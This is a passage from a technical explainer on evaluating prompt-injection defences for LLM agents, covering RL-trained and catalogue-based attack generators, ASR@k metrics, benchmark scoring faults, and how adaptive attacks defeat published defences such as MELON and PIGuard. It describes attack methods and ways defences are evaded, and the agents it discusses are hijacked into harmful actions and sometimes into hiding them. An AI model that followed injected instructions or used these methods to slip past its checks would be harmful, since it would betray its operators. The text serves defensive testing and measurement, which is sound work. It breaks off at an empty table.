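The searches so far start afresh on each target. Reinforcement learning instead trains the attacking model itself, so that it becomes better at writing injections in general. The model writes a group of injections for a case and gets 1 for each one that works and 0 for each one that fails. Training then makes the better ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, compares each result with the rest of its group:

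*advantage = (result − group average) / group standard deviation*

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that text again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all ten injections in a group fail, every result equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A strong defence blocks nearly every injection at first, so in most early groups all ten fail.

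If one of the ten texts succeeds, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the success gets an advantage of 3 and each failure gets −⅓. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems that follow. The model copies the few texts that happened to work, so its output becomes repetitive and it stops finding new approaches. The failures also obscure the success, because the nine together carry as much weight as the success does, although each shows only that one text didn't work.

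PISmith adds a correction for each problem. The first rewards varied output, with a larger reward when successes are rare. It applies only when variety has fallen below a set level, because a constant reward would push the model towards gibberish. The second correction multiplies the advantage of rare successes. For example, if the multiplier had a maximum of five and began to apply below a success rate of 50%, a single success in ten would have its advantage multiplied by 4.2, from 3 to 12.6. The multiplier returns to 1 as the attacks improve.

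Yin and colleagues tested both corrections against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which PIArena lists as SecAlign++. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over PIArena's 13 datasets:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 5% |
| With extra weight for rare successes | 9% |
| With the reward for variety | 57% |
| With both | 87% |

Extra weight does little by itself because the model soon has almost no successes to learn from. Rewarding variety keeps producing successes, and the extra weight then helps the model learn more from them.

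PISmith's fully trained attacker succeeded in practically every case when given ten attempts at each. PIArena's search had succeeded in 21% of cases against the same defence. RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker that trains on defended and undefended models together, reached 48% with one attempt and 70% with ten. PISmith trained on only 100 cases from one question-answering dataset, but its attacks also worked on 12 other datasets. Because it trained against the same defended model that it later attacked, this shows transfer to new tasks but leaves open whether the attacks would work against another defence.

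Results against agents depended on the benchmark. On InjecAgent, which tests a single decision by the agent, PISmith succeeded in 95% to 100% of single attempts, depending on the model. AgentDojo was harder, because the agent has to work through a whole task and fill in the attacker's details correctly. PISmith trained on AgentDojo's office tasks and then attacked the whole benchmark, which includes those tasks. Against GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025, it succeeded in 24% of single attempts and broke 38% of cases within ten attempts. The best fixed template succeeded in 2%. When Yin and colleagues added training tasks from a second benchmark, PISmith's figures rose to 52% and 75%. A tester who had stopped after the first run would have thought the model was more resistant than it was, because the attack's training had limited its success.

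### Many techniques instead of one

A search that rewards success tends to return to whatever worked before. An operator who fixes the weakness it found still has a policy with the weaknesses it never tried. AutoPI therefore works through a catalogue of ways to construct an injection, with six broad classes, such as false authority, disguised text and fictional framing, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

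For each case, AutoPI tries a seed, then has a model write one injection for each sub-technique, which makes 133 attempts. It can then write three new versions of every failure, for up to 529 attempts. Alternatively, it can skip the catalogue and rewrite the seed up to 600 times. By default it stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis ran all of these on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model:

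| Search | Most attempts per case | Cases broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| Catalogue | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| Catalogue and rewrites | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| Rewrites of the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |

Rewriting the seed broke the most cases, but 99% of its successes kept a technique from the seed. If an operator learned to block those techniques, the 68.2% figure would be a poor guide to the remaining vulnerability. The catalogue broke fewer cases but found more kinds of weakness. A tester should therefore rewrite a strong seed to estimate the risk and use the catalogue to find what needs repair.

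The first choice depends on having a strong seed attack. AgentDojo's standard attack, which was written for that benchmark, broke none of the 41 cases in the IPI Arena benchmark when used unchanged. With up to 529 attempts per case, rewriting it broke 12 cases, while the catalogue and its rewrites broke 14.

The technique counts may favor AutoPI, because it gets its attacks from the same catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. To guard against this, they had Claude Opus 5.5 label the first successful text from each broken case three times, without telling it which attacker had written the text. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and the next best attacker covered 20.4. AutoPI still led by this measure, but by less than in the full counts of 31 and 22.

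Even an adaptive search can miss a weakness if it abandons a technique too soon. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which a general attacker with 150 attempts broke 40% of cases. An attacker restricted to text that imitates a new turn in the conversation broke 64% of the same cases. The general attacker could also use that technique, but evidently didn't pursue it far enough. After a broad search, each technique that showed promise is worth a deeper search.

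A thorough search can also find very little. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, AutoPI broke 6 of 97 cases with up to 529 attempts on each. The seed alone had broken 4. Two attackers with prior training broke 5 each, and a difference of one case is too small to rank the methods. The result suggests that the model itself now resists much of what these tools can write. The test didn't measure the effect of a review policy, since the model ran without one.

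### Choosing a method

The four search tools compare as follows. A GPU-second is one second of work by one graphics processor:

| Tool | What the attacker knows and sees | Cost | Variety | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIArena | The user's request and the stage that stopped the attack | About 8 seconds per case | Ten styles of rewriting | Little, as each case starts afresh |
| AutoDojo | Success or failure | 2.9 GPU-seconds per attempt | 21 of 34 techniques | One text serves several user requests |
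| PISmith | The user's request and success or failure | Training, then one to ten attempts per case | Narrows unless training rewards variety | Attacks work on new tasks with the same defence |
| AutoPI | The user's request, success or failure, and the transcript | 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt | 31 of 34 techniques | Some attacks work on defended agents |

The figures for AutoDojo's computing use and variety come from Damianakis and Psounis, who ran it against Qwen3.6-35B in the same three workplaces its developers used. It succeeded in 62.2% of cases, compared with 73.6% for AutoPI's catalogue and rewrites and 86.9% for rewrites of the seed. AutoDojo also used about three times its share of computing. But AutoPI's attacker, unlike AutoDojo's, has access to the user's request, so part of the difference may come from better information rather than a better search.

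Training helps when live attempts are scarce. Climbing the Hill, one of the trained attackers in the same comparison, broke 42.6% of AgentDojo cases on its first attempt, while AutoPI's seed broke 10.4%. Its training would take an estimated 78 hours on one graphics processor, which is feasible for a patient attacker. The refund desk's customer has only twenty tickets a month, but he can rehearse on a copy for as long as he likes, so a trained attacker with twenty attempts represents him better than an untrained one with six hundred.

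All four tools mainly change the wording of an attack. They keep the attacker's goal fixed and don't search for the best place to put the text, so none would have found the fourth attempt at the refund desk, where the customer asked for less money and used another field. To test a review policy, a tester also has to vary the goal and the placement, for example by running the search separately for each field and for an amount on each side of every threshold.

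The reviewer also has to be present during the search. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on the undefended agent and replayed each one once, unchanged, with a defence added. The three defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, all restrict what the agent may do. On the 351 cases that all three supported, 7.7% of the attacks worked again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. These figures measure how well the defences stop attacks that were tuned without them. An attacker who tuned the attacks with the defences switched on would do at least as well, given a good enough search.

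## Counting successes and checking the test

A search like AutoPI's produces thousands of transcripts, and the success rate depends on how the tester counts them. Suppose a tester at the shop picks ten kinds of false refund claim and sends twenty tickets for each. Six of the 200 tickets lead to a payment: four for one kind of claim, and one each for two others. The tester can report this in several ways:

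- Per attempt, 6 of 200 tickets worked, which is 3%.
- Per target, 3 of 10 kinds of claim worked at least once, which is 30%. This is ASR@20.
- Per campaign, the whole series counts once, and it succeeded because the attacker got paid. Turning this into a rate would mean repeating the whole series many times.

The shop can estimate its losses from the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts it expects. The rate per target shows what needs repair. The rate per campaign matters most when a single success is enough for the attacker. If he sends an injection to 1,000 mailboxes and each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, he can expect about five successes and has an over 99% chance of at least one.

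### From one attempt to twenty-five

If every attempt on a target has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one works is therefore:

*ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

With a 5% chance per attempt and 25 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%.

Real attempts rarely meet these conditions. Suppose attempts never succeed against half the targets and succeed 10% of the time against the other half. The average is still 5% per attempt, but ASR@25 is only 46%, because more attempts don't help against the first half. Any difference in success rate between targets lowers the result in this way. Near-copies of one text have a similar effect, since if the first fails, the rest will usually fail for the same reason. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, because later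 attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

The formula can be far off, as the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show (The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* also reports them). From a 4.7% success rate at one attempt, the formula predicts 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. It also overestimates the risk for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks on that model in a graphical interface without safeguards worked 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, while the formula predicts 86% after only ten. Some targets apparently resisted almost everything. A tester who wants to know ASR@100 therefore has to make a hundred attempts per target rather than calculate it from the first attempt.

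### Half a percent per attempt, a third of the scenarios

A public contest shows that attackers can break many targets even when only a small share of attempts succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models, most of them from 2025. Each scenario gave the attacker one place to put text, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. Attackers could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The models ran without extra filters, so the contest tested the models and not a review policy.

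Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts against it, but they broke 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. Attackers succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against it and broke all 37 scenarios.

Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke far fewer, partly because they spread their effort unevenly and probably because some scenarios were much harder than others. The average success rate therefore understates the risk for an operator whose agent does one of the 13 vulnerable tasks.

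The rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try a text, read the agent's reply, and only then decide whether to submit it for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of tries succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure, which is fairer because it includes the failures that participants chose not to submit.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final message revealed the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the requirements in about half of those, which gives the 8.5%. At the refund desk, a payment is a loss even if the agent mentions it afterwards, so the shop should count the 16%.

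A single success doesn't show that an attack is reliable. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had broken, many failed. ASR@k counts a target as broken after one success, which is right if the attacker wants only one payment. A tester should still rerun each success several times, because a text that works nine times in ten is a more urgent problem than one that worked once.

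### No successes in a hundred cases

Suppose the shop runs 100 fixed cases and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, all 100 cases would fail about 5% of the time (0.97^100), so at the usual 95% confidence level the tester can rule out rates above about 3%. In general, after no successes in *n* cases, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

The 95% means that if many testers each drew 100 cases at random from the same source and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for that source. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn, not for an attacker who uses a different source. If all 100 cases put the injection in tickets, the 3% limit applies only to attacks in tickets like those. An attack through the delivery note could work 30% of the time, or every time, and the shop's test result would have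 been the same.

Even for the kind of attack tested, the limit assumes that the cases are independent. If a tester makes 100 cases by combining five templates with twenty goals, and success depends mainly on the template, the suite is closer to five independent cases than to 100.

The public contest has the same problem on a larger scale. Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 4.82% against agents that use tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is narrow because there were many attempts. But about 50 of the 464 participants accounted for 88% of the activity, and many attempts were variations on one person's idea. A contest with different participants could easily produce a rate outside that interval.

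In an adaptive test, each attempt depends on the ones before it, so the tester should calculate the confidence interval from the number of targets rather than the number of attempts. If an attacker makes 25 attempts on each of 40 targets and breaks 10 targets, ASR@25 is 25%, with an interval from about 14% to 40%.

Intervals this wide often make it impossible to say which of two policies is better. Of Shaw's 43 attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, one succeeded without any defence, and none succeeded when code limited the agent to the tools its task needed. The intervals were 0.4% to 12.1% and 0% to 8.2%, so the defence may have had no effect. Shaw calculated that even to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35%, a tester would need 62 attacks with each policy.

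### Five hundred rounds

A test can also be too short. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's standing instructions and had a language model try to extract them. In each round, the attacking model sent ten attacks, kept the five best, and used the chatbot's replies to write the next ten. These were direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, and the goal was disclosure, so the numbers don't carry over to an injection in a ticket. They do show how a defence can fail late in a search.

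Each leaked secret scored 0.3, and fragments of the other instructions scored less. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, no chatbot with a defence had leaked enough to score 0.9. Deep and colleagues then continued each campaign until the score reached 0.9 or the attacker had used up 500 rounds:

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
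| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the instructions | 277 |
| Filter on the chatbot's replies | Not within 500 |
| All of these together | Not within 500 |

A tester who stopped after 25 rounds would have missed all five failures, and one who stopped after 250 would have missed the last. The attacker typically got nothing or a few harmless fragments for a long time, then nearly everything in a single round. A long run of failed attacks is therefore a poor reason to stop, and it is better to continue until the budget in the threat model runs out.

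The table is weak evidence about which defence is best, because Deep and colleagues report repeated campaigns only for the two defences that held. Another run might well reverse the order of the defences listed at rounds 247 and 277. The paper's leak rates also show why a report should state what it counts. Deep and colleagues define the rate as a share of rounds, but they give 0.4% for one defence after 25 rounds, which would be a tenth of a round. The figure fits one leak in 250 attacks.

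The two defences that held both used code to block any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues ran 15,000 attacks on them without a leak, which would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 0.02%. But their scoring code also looked for leaks by matching exact text. If the chatbot encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the reply could pass the filter and be scored as no leak. They acknowledge this weakness. Nearly all of them work for Swept AI, a company that offers such tests and is recommended in the paper.

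### Faults that give believable figures

The scoring can be wrong in less obvious ways. The benchmark Shaw audited failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever the agent used it for. At the shop, this rule would count every honest refund as a theft. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by this rule and again by what the agent had done with the tool, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

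The benchmark also had legitimate tasks that needed files missing from its simulated environment. When an agent failed such a task, the benchmark counted the failure as a false rejection by the defence. A sign of this error was that even an agent with no defence had a high rate of "false rejections". In Shaw's runs, correcting for such failures lowered the rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. Finally, the benchmark saved only percentages, not transcripts, so nobody could have found these faults from its results.

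A test can miss a real weakness if the injection is never delivered, or report one that doesn't exist if it scores attacks by tool name. Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the original benchmark, but followed none of the 43 injections after Shaw's repairs. Shaw examined only one benchmark, so it isn't clear how common such faults are.

### Four checks before counting

A tester can catch most of these faults with a few checks:

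1. The injection reached the agent. The tester should look for the planted text in each transcript, at the point where the agent reads it. Shaw's software refuses to start a run if the chosen place doesn't exist or the user's task gives the agent no reason to read it.
2. The undefended agent can be hijacked. Otherwise, as with Llama, a rate of zero is no evidence for the review policy. One model in Shaw's study, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, couldn't carry out any of ten simple tool tasks, so Shaw treats its security as unmeasurable.
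3. The success judge is right. The tester should give it transcripts with known answers, such as an honest refund, a theft and a theft that the supervisor stopped, and read a sample of its other verdicts.
4. Ordinary tasks still work. The tester should run the same honest tickets with the policy on and off, and check whether the agent finishes its honest work during an attack. A policy that blocks every refund would otherwise get a perfect score.

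Judge errors matter more as the attempt budget grows. Suppose no attack works, but the judge wrongly reports success 2% of the time, independently on each attempt. After 25 attempts per target, the tester would report that about 40% of the targets were broken. A search makes this worse if it keeps whatever the judge scores highly, because it can favor attacks that fool the judge instead of the agent. The tester should therefore read the transcript of the first success on every target before counting it.

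The fourth check needs enough honest tasks to be informative. When Shaw limited Llama's tools, the false rejection rate rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, but with 12 honest tasks this is an increase from one false rejection to two.

### How developers report attempts

Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. The figures look alike but often measure different things.

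In its own tests, OpenAI measures resistance to indirect injections as an average per attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The first figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses a stricter measure for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a budget of *n*.

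A success rate per attempt differs from ASR@k, even when the attacker has a large budget. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment, but reported the share of all attacks that worked, which was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in every environment, it could have broken anywhere from 1.4% to 100% of the environments.

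Attack success depends heavily on what the agent is doing and which safeguards are on, and the system card for Opus 4.6 reports results separately for these conditions. According to VentureBeat, attacks in one coding environment never worked in 200 attempts. In the graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts worked in a coding environment without safeguards. This doesn't prove that the newer model is weaker, because the attacks or the environment may have changed.

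The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5, released in July 2026. The true rate in scenarios like these could still be about 2%. The result appears to include Anthropic's safeguards, since Anthropic gives a rate of 3.70% without them when the model uses extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The 3.70% rate is the relevant one for an operator who runs the model without those safeguards.

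Anthropic and OpenAI also report how often attacks succeed within a given number of attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates against Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra. But OpenAI's figure comes from a set of 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected in contests earlier in 2026, so the attempts don't represent an attacker who revises the text after seeing how Astra responds.

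Such a set may also contain many attacks that were unlikely to work on a strong model. Dziemian and colleagues built a similar set of 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, and only 44 came from successes against Opus 4.5. None of the attacks taken from successes against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how uncertain comparisons between system cards are. The attack success rate against it within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The two companies may have used different attacks, safeguards or versions of the model. If Astra's 8.5% shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 6%, still well above Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5 is therefore probably more resistant to these attacks, but neither card shows how either model would fare against an attacker who adapts to it over hundreds of attempts.

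## How far fixed suites understate the risk, and why

Measuring how much a fixed suite misses requires two attack success rates for the same defence, one for prepared attacks and one for revised attacks. Several studies report both. In some, the rate rises from near zero to above 90% when the attacks are revised, and in others it changes little.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues attacked each of their twelve published defences with whichever method they thought most likely to work. They had four methods to choose from:

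- Gradient attacks use a model's internal calculations to decide which words to change, so they need full access to the model.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, as PISmith does.
- Search uses a genetic algorithm, with a language model to rewrite the texts.
- Human testers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the other defences deal with prompt injection:

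| Defence | What it does | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Sets trusted text apart with special markers | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
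| MetaSecAlign | Has the same aim, with a later training method | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

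The clearest before-and-after comparisons come from AgentDojo. With its standard attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% for their defense. Adaptive attacks raised all three rates to 95% or more. For most other defenses, the earlier figure comes from the developers' own tests, which may have differed in other ways besides the attacks.

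These numbers don't measure the risk in daily use. Some of the attackers' goals were easy. Against StruQ, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase. Nasr and colleagues also allowed the attackers a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The refund desk therefore can't use the study to estimate how many tickets a customer would need for a successful attack.

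On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers together broke every scenario. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find. This doesn't show that a typical person does better than the search, because the testers' result combines the efforts of hundreds of people.

### More tries for the same attacker

*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, makes a more controlled comparison, using the same 21 scenarios, attackers, defenders and scoring for both of its figures. The attacker is a language model that receives the defender's earlier replies and changes its approach, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Attacks succeed 0% to 1% of the time if only the first round counts, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

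Some of that rise could be luck. An attack with an independent 1% chance of success per round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. To find out how much the attacker learned, a tester can send the first text 15 times unchanged and compare the result with that of the adaptive attack.

Even the higher figures may be too low, because a tester who uses one attacking model will probably miss weaknesses that another would find. Jain and colleagues pooled the successes of three attacking models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model had found.

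In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with injections that a commercial browser agent had encountered, mostly on live websites. They tried each injection unchanged, then let an attacking model revise it after every failure, for up to 64 attempts in total. The model could change the injection's wording, formatting and placement, but not the rest of the page, the user's task or the attacker's goal.

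The table shows the results for seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The third column isn't from the study. It applies the formula for ASR@k, with 64 attempts, to the success rate of the original injection. The result is a ceiling, because some tasks are harder than others:

| Agent's model | Original injection | Ceiling for 64 unrevised attempts | Revised injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
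| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.6% |

Repetition alone can't explain Kimi K2's rise, so the revisions must have helped a great deal. Its 0.59% success rate comes from only six successes, but even at the top of the confidence interval, about 1.3%, the ceiling for repetition would be 56%. For the two Gemini models and DeepSeek, the figures alone don't show how much of the rise came from revision and how much from repetition. Sonnet 5 stayed far below its ceiling, probably because the original injections worked on a few easy tasks and most of the others were much harder.

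The rise also depends on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, revised injections succeeded in 40.6% of cases where the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, but in 7.9% of cases where the attacker needed the agent to change something in the application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%. The lower figures are more relevant to the refund desk, because a payment is an action. But these agents had no review policy, so the attacker only had to adapt to the model.

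### Where the gap is small

When a fixed attack already succeeds often, an adaptive attack can't improve on it much. If the fixed attack succeeds 90% of the time, the adaptive one can add at most ten percentage points. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in agents that use websites.

Zhang and colleagues' attacks are pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, pass a security check or allow notifications. The button leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file. The fixed suite has 180 pages for each type of agent, combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three goals. In the adaptive test, a language model that knows how the defence works revises the pop-up's text and the page's background for up to ten rounds, using the defence's output. They then run the chosen page three more times,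 so that one lucky success during the search doesn't decide the result.

They also ran the agent on pop-ups from VPI-Bench, an older fixed suite whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly. For agents that read both the screenshot and the page's list of buttons and fields, the share of runs that reached the attacker's goal was:

| Defence | Older fixed pop-ups | New fixed pop-ups | Revised pop-ups |
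|---|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B, which classifies pages | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, which examines screenshots | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the user's task | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

WARD-2B seems perfect on the older suite but nearly useless on the new one, even before anyone adapts an attack to it. Revising the attacks adds only five points because the undefended agent already fell for 89.3% of the new pop-ups, and WARD-2B stopped very few of them. A small gap between fixed and adaptive attacks can therefore mean that a defence does almost nothing.

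The older pop-up attacks were also harder to complete. The undefended agent reached the attacker's goal in only 35.1% of runs, mostly because some goals took several steps. But this doesn't explain the zeros, since the three defences stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked.

SnapGuard gave the attacker much more freedom and had a weakness that was easy to exploit. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and plain borders happened to push most of the fixed pages below the threshold. The attacker could see the measured values and change the background. SnapGuard's low figure on the fixed pages was therefore partly an accident, because it had been responding mainly to how the pages looked.

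DeAction's gap is small for a different reason. The attacker could rewrite a pop-up but not change its goal, and granting a permission has little to do with finding a cheap television, however the pop-up is worded. Revised attacks succeeded on 43.3% of the pages that sought a permission and averaged about 90% on the other two goals, so an attacker who could choose the goal would do much better than 74.1%.

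DeAction was also less effective in agents that see only screenshots, where revision raised the attack success rate from 60.9% to 88.3%. It protected better in the first setting, but it also raised an alarm there in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

### Seven defences on AgentDojo

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a similar mix of large and small gaps. They ran five fixed templates and six adaptive attacks against seven defences in AgentDojo. The table shows the most successful attack of each kind when the agent ran Qwen3-4B:

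| Defence | Best fixed attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |

The average across the seven defences rises from 21.7% to 41.8%. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average rises by only 11.5 points.

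The two columns cover different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 because they were too expensive to run on more. He and colleagues chose those 40 because a fixed attack had already worked against the undefended agent in each one, so they were easier targets. This choice may explain part of the rise.

The row without a defence gives a rough idea of how large that part is, since the rate rises by 11 points there even though the attacker has no defence to adapt to. Spotlighting's rise of seven points is therefore no evidence that the attacker exploited a weakness in Spotlighting. PIGuard's rise of 44 points is much harder to explain this way. PIGuard cut the rate from 46.2% to 5.7% against fixed attacks, but only from 57.5% to 50.0% against adaptive ones. With 40 cases, that last difference is only three successful attacks.

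A buyer who relied on the fixed attacks would choose PIGuard over Prompt Sandwiching, but the adaptive attacks reverse that order, much as they did for the two review policies in the 500-item example. No standard multiplier would correct the fixed figures, because adaptation multiplied the attack success rate by about 1.05 for DeAction in the browser setting and by more than 160 for Kimi K2.

### Five causes

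A fixed suite can give too low a figure for five reasons:

- **Known wording:** the suite contains phrases that the defence recognises, and an attacker can use others.
- **Fixed placement:** the suite puts the text where the policy looks.
- **One attempt:** the suite tries each attack once, and an attacker can try again.
- **A fitted defence:** the developers trained or adjusted the defence on attacks like those in the suite.
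- **No response to the policy:** nothing in the suite exploits the rules or weaknesses of this particular defence.

Most studies change several of these at once. The revised injections in *BrowseSafe++* differ from the originals in wording, placement and number of attempts. The revised pop-ups stay in the same place, and the extra runs reduce the role of luck, but the attacker both changes the wording and responds to the defence. The following comparisons come closer to isolating one cause each:

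| Cause | Comparison | Success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Known wording | PromptGuard against two different fixed templates | 0.0% and 31.2% |
| Fixed placement | The same text at the start and at the end of an item | 39.5% and 51.2% |
| One attempt | One round and 15 rounds by the same attacker | 0–1% and 8.3–19.0% |
| A fitted defence | The same search against a model trained on varied attacks and one trained on fixed attacks | 17.5% and 50.0% |
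| No response to the policy | A search against MELON without and with knowledge of how it works | 76% and 95% |

The PromptGuard figures come from He and colleagues and involve no adaptation. A suite with only the first template would have given PromptGuard a perfect score. The placement figures come from Guo and colleagues, who moved one text among 36 places. These figures probably understate the effect of placement on a review policy, because they measure whether the model follows the text, not whether a check covers the place.

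The fitted-defence comparison comes from RETA, a defence that He and colleagues built by training the agent's model. One version was trained only on six fixed attacks, and another on attacks generated by an attacker that had been trained with a reward for using new strategies. The search succeeded in 50.0% of cases against the first version, not far below the 57.5% with no defence. Fixed attacks left out of its training succeeded 26.0% of the time, compared with 4.2% against the second version.

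Generated attacks don't solve this problem if they are all alike. In an earlier trial, He and colleagues trained an attacker without the reward for new strategies, and its attacks settled on two templates. After training on these attacks, the model followed an unfamiliar kind of fixed attack in 30.7% of cases, up from 25.7%.

A detector trained on the attacks in a fixed suite can score perfectly on that suite and still be poor at telling attacks from legitimate content. When Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, the success rate of the fixed pop-ups in the browser setting fell from 87.0% to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 76.7% of pages on which the pop-up was a legitimate notice, up from 1.1%. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A suite of only those attack pages would have shown the improvement but not the false positives.

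Attacks on MELON show how an attacker can adapt to a known policy. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text, and MELON flags it. Nasr and colleagues first ran a search that used no information about this defence. It still reached a 76% success rate, because it happened to find texts that worked only in the run with the user's request. When the attacking model could read how MELON works, it soon wrote injections that made an exception for summaries, and the success rate rose to 95%.

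In this case, knowledge of the defence added 19 points to a search that already worked well. It could add much more against a policy with an unguarded field or a fixed threshold.

### Separating the causes at the refund desk

A tester can find out which causes matter for a particular policy by relaxing one restriction at a time. In an invented example, the shop's tester has 40 false refund claims and allows up to twenty tickets for each:

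| Run | What the attacker may do | Claims that led to a payment |
|---|---|---|
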